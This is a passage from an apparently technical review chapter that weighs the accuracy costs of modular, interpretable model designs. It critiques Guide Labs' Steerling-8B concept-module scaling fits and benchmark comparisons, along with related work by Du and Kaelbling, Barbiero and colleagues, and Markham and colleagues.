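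Here $T$ measures the dependence between the four variables. If they are independent, $T$ is zero and the separate model is more accurate at any sample size. But if $T$ is 0.1, the joint model becomes more accurate at about 50,000 examples. With 500,000 examples, the joint model's error is about 0.01, while the separate model's error is still 0.1 because it wrongly assumes the variables are independent, however much data it has.

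Ainsworth and colleagues' model of walking (Section 3) follows this pattern, since its built-in structure helped with two training recordings but not with ten.

Du and Kaelbling also report small experiments. In one, two models, each trained on one factor of a simple distribution, were together more accurate than a monolithic model trained on the combined distribution with the same total amount of data. In another, a monolithic model learned whole trajectories through a maze, while a factorised model learned short chunks and assumed that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. With few recorded episodes, the factorised model simulated the movement more accurately, and it also needed fewer training steps. Its assumption was reasonable because the state included velocity as well as position, but would have been false with position alone.

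However, the count of $K^4$ exaggerates the disadvantage of a monolithic neural network, because it assumes that the model learns each combination from scratch. A network uses the same weights for all combinations, so it can learn about blue cubes from red cubes and blue balls. In Gaudi and colleagues' test with missing combinations (Section 4), requesting both properties together from one network worked better than adding the separate scores. Those scores reflected the dependence between the properties in the training data, so the condition for the modular design's gain didn't hold.

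### How the cost changes with size

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs made the most detailed measurements of the drawbacks of modular design in language models. They compared four families of models: autoregressive models (which write one token after another), text diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module from Section 6. They trained all four on the same text, with the same optimiser and learning rate.

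They trained each family at four compute budgets. For each budget they tried four to six model sizes and adjusted the amount of text to keep the total computation within 15% of the target, so a smaller model read more text. They then fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best size $P^*$ and the lowest loss $L^*$, and fitted two power laws across the budgets:

$$P^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha_P}, \qquad L^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha_L}$$

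where $C$ is the computation. A separate fit to all the models gave an exponent for the amount of text and a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.

| Family | Size exponent | Text exponent | Loss exponent | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 | 0.445 | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 | 0.524 | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | 0.481 | −0.053 | 2.658 |
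| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 or 0.503 | 0.374 | −0.072 | 1.942 |

The last size exponent is uncertain because an appendix gives 0.686 in its text and 0.503 in its table. The uncertainty intervals for the text exponents overlap within each pair, so the paired exponents don't clearly differ.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module causes "a small, fixed" shift in the exponents and that its performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. But a fixed shift in an exponent makes the gap between the models change with scale. Ten times the computation lowers the autoregressive model's loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it, and the diffusion models' loss by about 11% and 15%. If these exponents hold at larger scales, the models with the module would catch up as they grow and eventually do better.

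The steeper curve is probably an artefact, as Madsen and colleagues partly recognise. Every model carries the same library of 33,732 named concepts, so the module takes up a larger share of a small model. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has roughly 10 million, but about 4% in Steerling-8B. By the paper's formula for compute, it also uses about two thirds of the computation per token at the smallest size, compared with about 3% at 8 billion parameters. The module therefore handicaps small models more than large ones, which makes the curve steeper. This could also explain the lower floors, since adding a module doesn't make the text itself more predictable.

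The range of compute is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" described in the abstract. The budgets in the appendix run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50, and the families with concepts cover a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, compared with predictions of 2.61 from the fit with a floor and 2.25 from a simple power law. The fit with a floor is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but it concerns only models with the module, so it doesn't show how well the same model would have done without one.

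The module's small share of an 8-billion-parameter model also depends on the concept library staying the same size. Madsen and colleagues hope to expand it to millions of concepts. At Steerling's width, each named concept needs 8,192 parameters, half to detect it and half for its vector. A million concepts would need 8.2 billion parameters, about as many as the rest of the model, unless engineers compressed them as they did the vectors of the unknown concepts.

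### Does the model become easier to read as it grows?

All four of Guide Labs' interpretability metrics (Section 6) improved with more computation, in both the autoregressive and the diffusion models. The concept loss and the dependence between known and unknown concepts improved mainly with model size, while the match between concept vectors and their names improved mainly with the amount of text. A designer with a fixed amount of computation therefore can't optimise all four at once.

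Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling's metrics in two ways, from total computation alone and from model size and amount of text separately.

| Metric | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence, known and unknown | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
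| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The dependence was better than the first prediction, as they highlight, but much worse than the second, which fitted the small models more closely. The measured value of 1.550 also comes after mid-training, which used a revised independence loss. Before mid-training it was 1.907. It rose again during instruction training (Section 6) and ended up worse than either prediction.

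These metrics do seem to improve with size, but the conclusion that the model becomes "easier" to understand applies only to what they measure. The transformer layers that compute the concept activations make up about 11% of the smallest model's parameters and about 96% of Steerling's. As the model grows, the module's relative overhead shrinks, but so does its share of what a person would have to understand.

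Some of Guide Labs' other tests changed one setting at a time and are easier to interpret. For example, the smaller model without a residual (Section 6) levelled off at about 31% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, instead of 36%. We would expect this drop from the argument about fewer solutions. With the residual, the module does not rule out any outputs.

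In another test, the researchers stopped supplying labelled concepts during training. Prediction and benchmark scores stayed the same, but the alignment rating stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when they supplied the labels half of the time. Adding the training phases for steering barely changed the average across five benchmarks, which was 51.9% with them and 52.0% without. Readability can therefore change without visibly affecting the usual measures of performance.

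### Steerling against other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average percentage scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-trained ones.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
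| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8%, so Steerling is about 6 points behind, or 11% in relative terms. This gap is the basis for the claim that it comes within about 10% of its peers. The average includes two older models that Steerling beats, and the other four lead it by 8 to 16 points. After instruction training, the gap to the peers' average grows to about 12 points, or 26%, and LLaDA, also a text diffusion model, leads by 21 points.

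The comparison can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because it includes no 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module. The models also differ in training methods and computation. Guide Labs' mistakes affected the score too. The first training run contained little mathematics, and a later run with more of it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%, so the module wasn't responsible for that weakness. A fair test would be to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one with the module and one without, using the same data, computation and masking schedule.

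### Can structure be free?

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They report that language models built according to their theory match equivalent opaque ones.

The theory starts from a person with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and sets three requirements. The first is that the model's concepts agree with the person's. If the person thinks a change makes an apple larger, the model's "size" score must rise, but it can rise by any amount. The second is that the concepts determine the output, so changing anything else must not change the prediction. The third is that the model combines concepts only in ways the person can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

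The first condition reduces accuracy little, since it fixes only the direction in which a score moves, but the second can reduce it a lot. Suppose the concepts are "red", "cube" and "grey background", and half of the cubes are on the left and half on the right. The concepts don't determine the side, so a model limited to them loses one bit per picture compared with a model that can store the position. Adding "position" to the list removes the loss, and so does adding a residual. Barbiero and colleagues allow for a residual and discuss how to shield the interpretable part from it. A model can then be both accurate and interpretable, but the concepts determine less of the output as the residual contributes more.

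Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, make a similar claim about image generators. They insert a "context module" in front of an existing decoder:

$$z \rightarrow \varepsilon \rightarrow c \rightarrow e \rightarrow x$$

The random input $z$ becomes $\varepsilon$, which has one block of noise for each concept. A linear layer turns $\varepsilon$ into $c$, which has one block of values for each concept, and another turns $c$ into the embedding $e$ that the decoder takes as input. The training pictures come in groups, with one ordinary group and one for each deliberately changed concept. Each group has its own version of the layer between $\varepsilon$ and $c$, and the versions differ only in the entries for the changed concept. To combine changes that never occurred together in training, the program swaps in the entries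 for several concepts at once.

The table compares the reconstruction error, in bits per dimension, of the same generator with and without the module. Both versions received pictures from all the groups. "Frozen" means that only the module was trained and the rest came from a finished model.

| Model | Simple shapes, independent factors | Simple shapes, dependent factors | Digits | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
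| Without the module | 0.446 | 0.746 | 0.139 | 0.559 |
| With the module | 0.519 | 0.828 | 0.135 | 0.528 |
| With the module, rest frozen | 0.559 | 0.889 | 0.161 | 0.609 |

Training everything together raised the error by 11 to 16% on the simple shapes and lowered it by 3 to 6% on the digits and 3D objects. The shapes used a small autoencoder and the others a much deeper one, so a large network may adapt to the structure more easily, although the images also differ. Freezing the rest of the generator gave worse results in all four cases. Markham and colleagues call the loss in quality minor and find no visible difference between the samples.

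The module helped with new combinations. On the shapes with independent factors, it reduced the distance between generated and real pictures of unseen combinations from 0.248 to 0.081. Much of this improvement is unsurprising, because the ordinary generator provides no way to request a particular change. On the 3D objects, the distance fell only from 0.056 to 0.051. Adding the module to a finished generator and continuing training gave a distance of 0.063, which is worse than without the module.

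Markham and colleagues say the architecture itself "imposes no constraints", although they accept that layers that are too narrow lose information. For example, if four concepts have ten numbers each, the second linear layer can give the decoder only a 40-dimensional slice of the possible embeddings, however large the embedding is. Wide enough blocks remove this limit and let the module preserve everything the generator could draw, but "colour" may then consist of a hundred unnamed numbers. There is also no separate residual, so anything that isn't on the list of concepts, such as texture, has to go into one of the concept blocks, and that block's label may then be incomplete.

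### Costs that the loss doesn't show

The context module needs a separate set of images for each concept, with that concept deliberately changed. A simulator can produce these easily, but someone would have to find or stage suitable photographs of faces or streets. Adding the module to a finished generator cuts training time by a factor of 2 to 10 but still requires these images.

Guide Labs' model required labelling that a monolithic model does not need. The company automated this labelling, but had to repeat it for the steering phases and again for the instruction data.

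Unfamiliar designs also lack tested settings. Guide Labs saw no sign in its small trials that the known and unknown concepts would start to overlap late in the full run. A masking schedule that had looked slightly better in the same trials later reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. The schedule is part of the diffusion method rather than the concept module, but both problems appeared only in the full run, which used 320 processors for about three weeks.

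Designers also have to choose the parts before they know whether the choice is right. Du and Kaelbling acknowledge that their method requires advance knowledge of which variables are independent. Methods that discover the parts (Section 4) can avoid this, but they leave the parts unnamed.

Madsen and colleagues fixed their list of concepts before training, and most of those concepts describe what a passage is about. An unlisted concept, such as a step in an arithmetic calculation, can be represented only in the unknown concepts or the residual. When they raised the number of unknown concepts from three times the number of named concepts to five times, none of their measures improved. They suggest that future concept lists could grow and that users could add to them. For a model like Steerling, each addition would probably require labelling more text and retraining the model.
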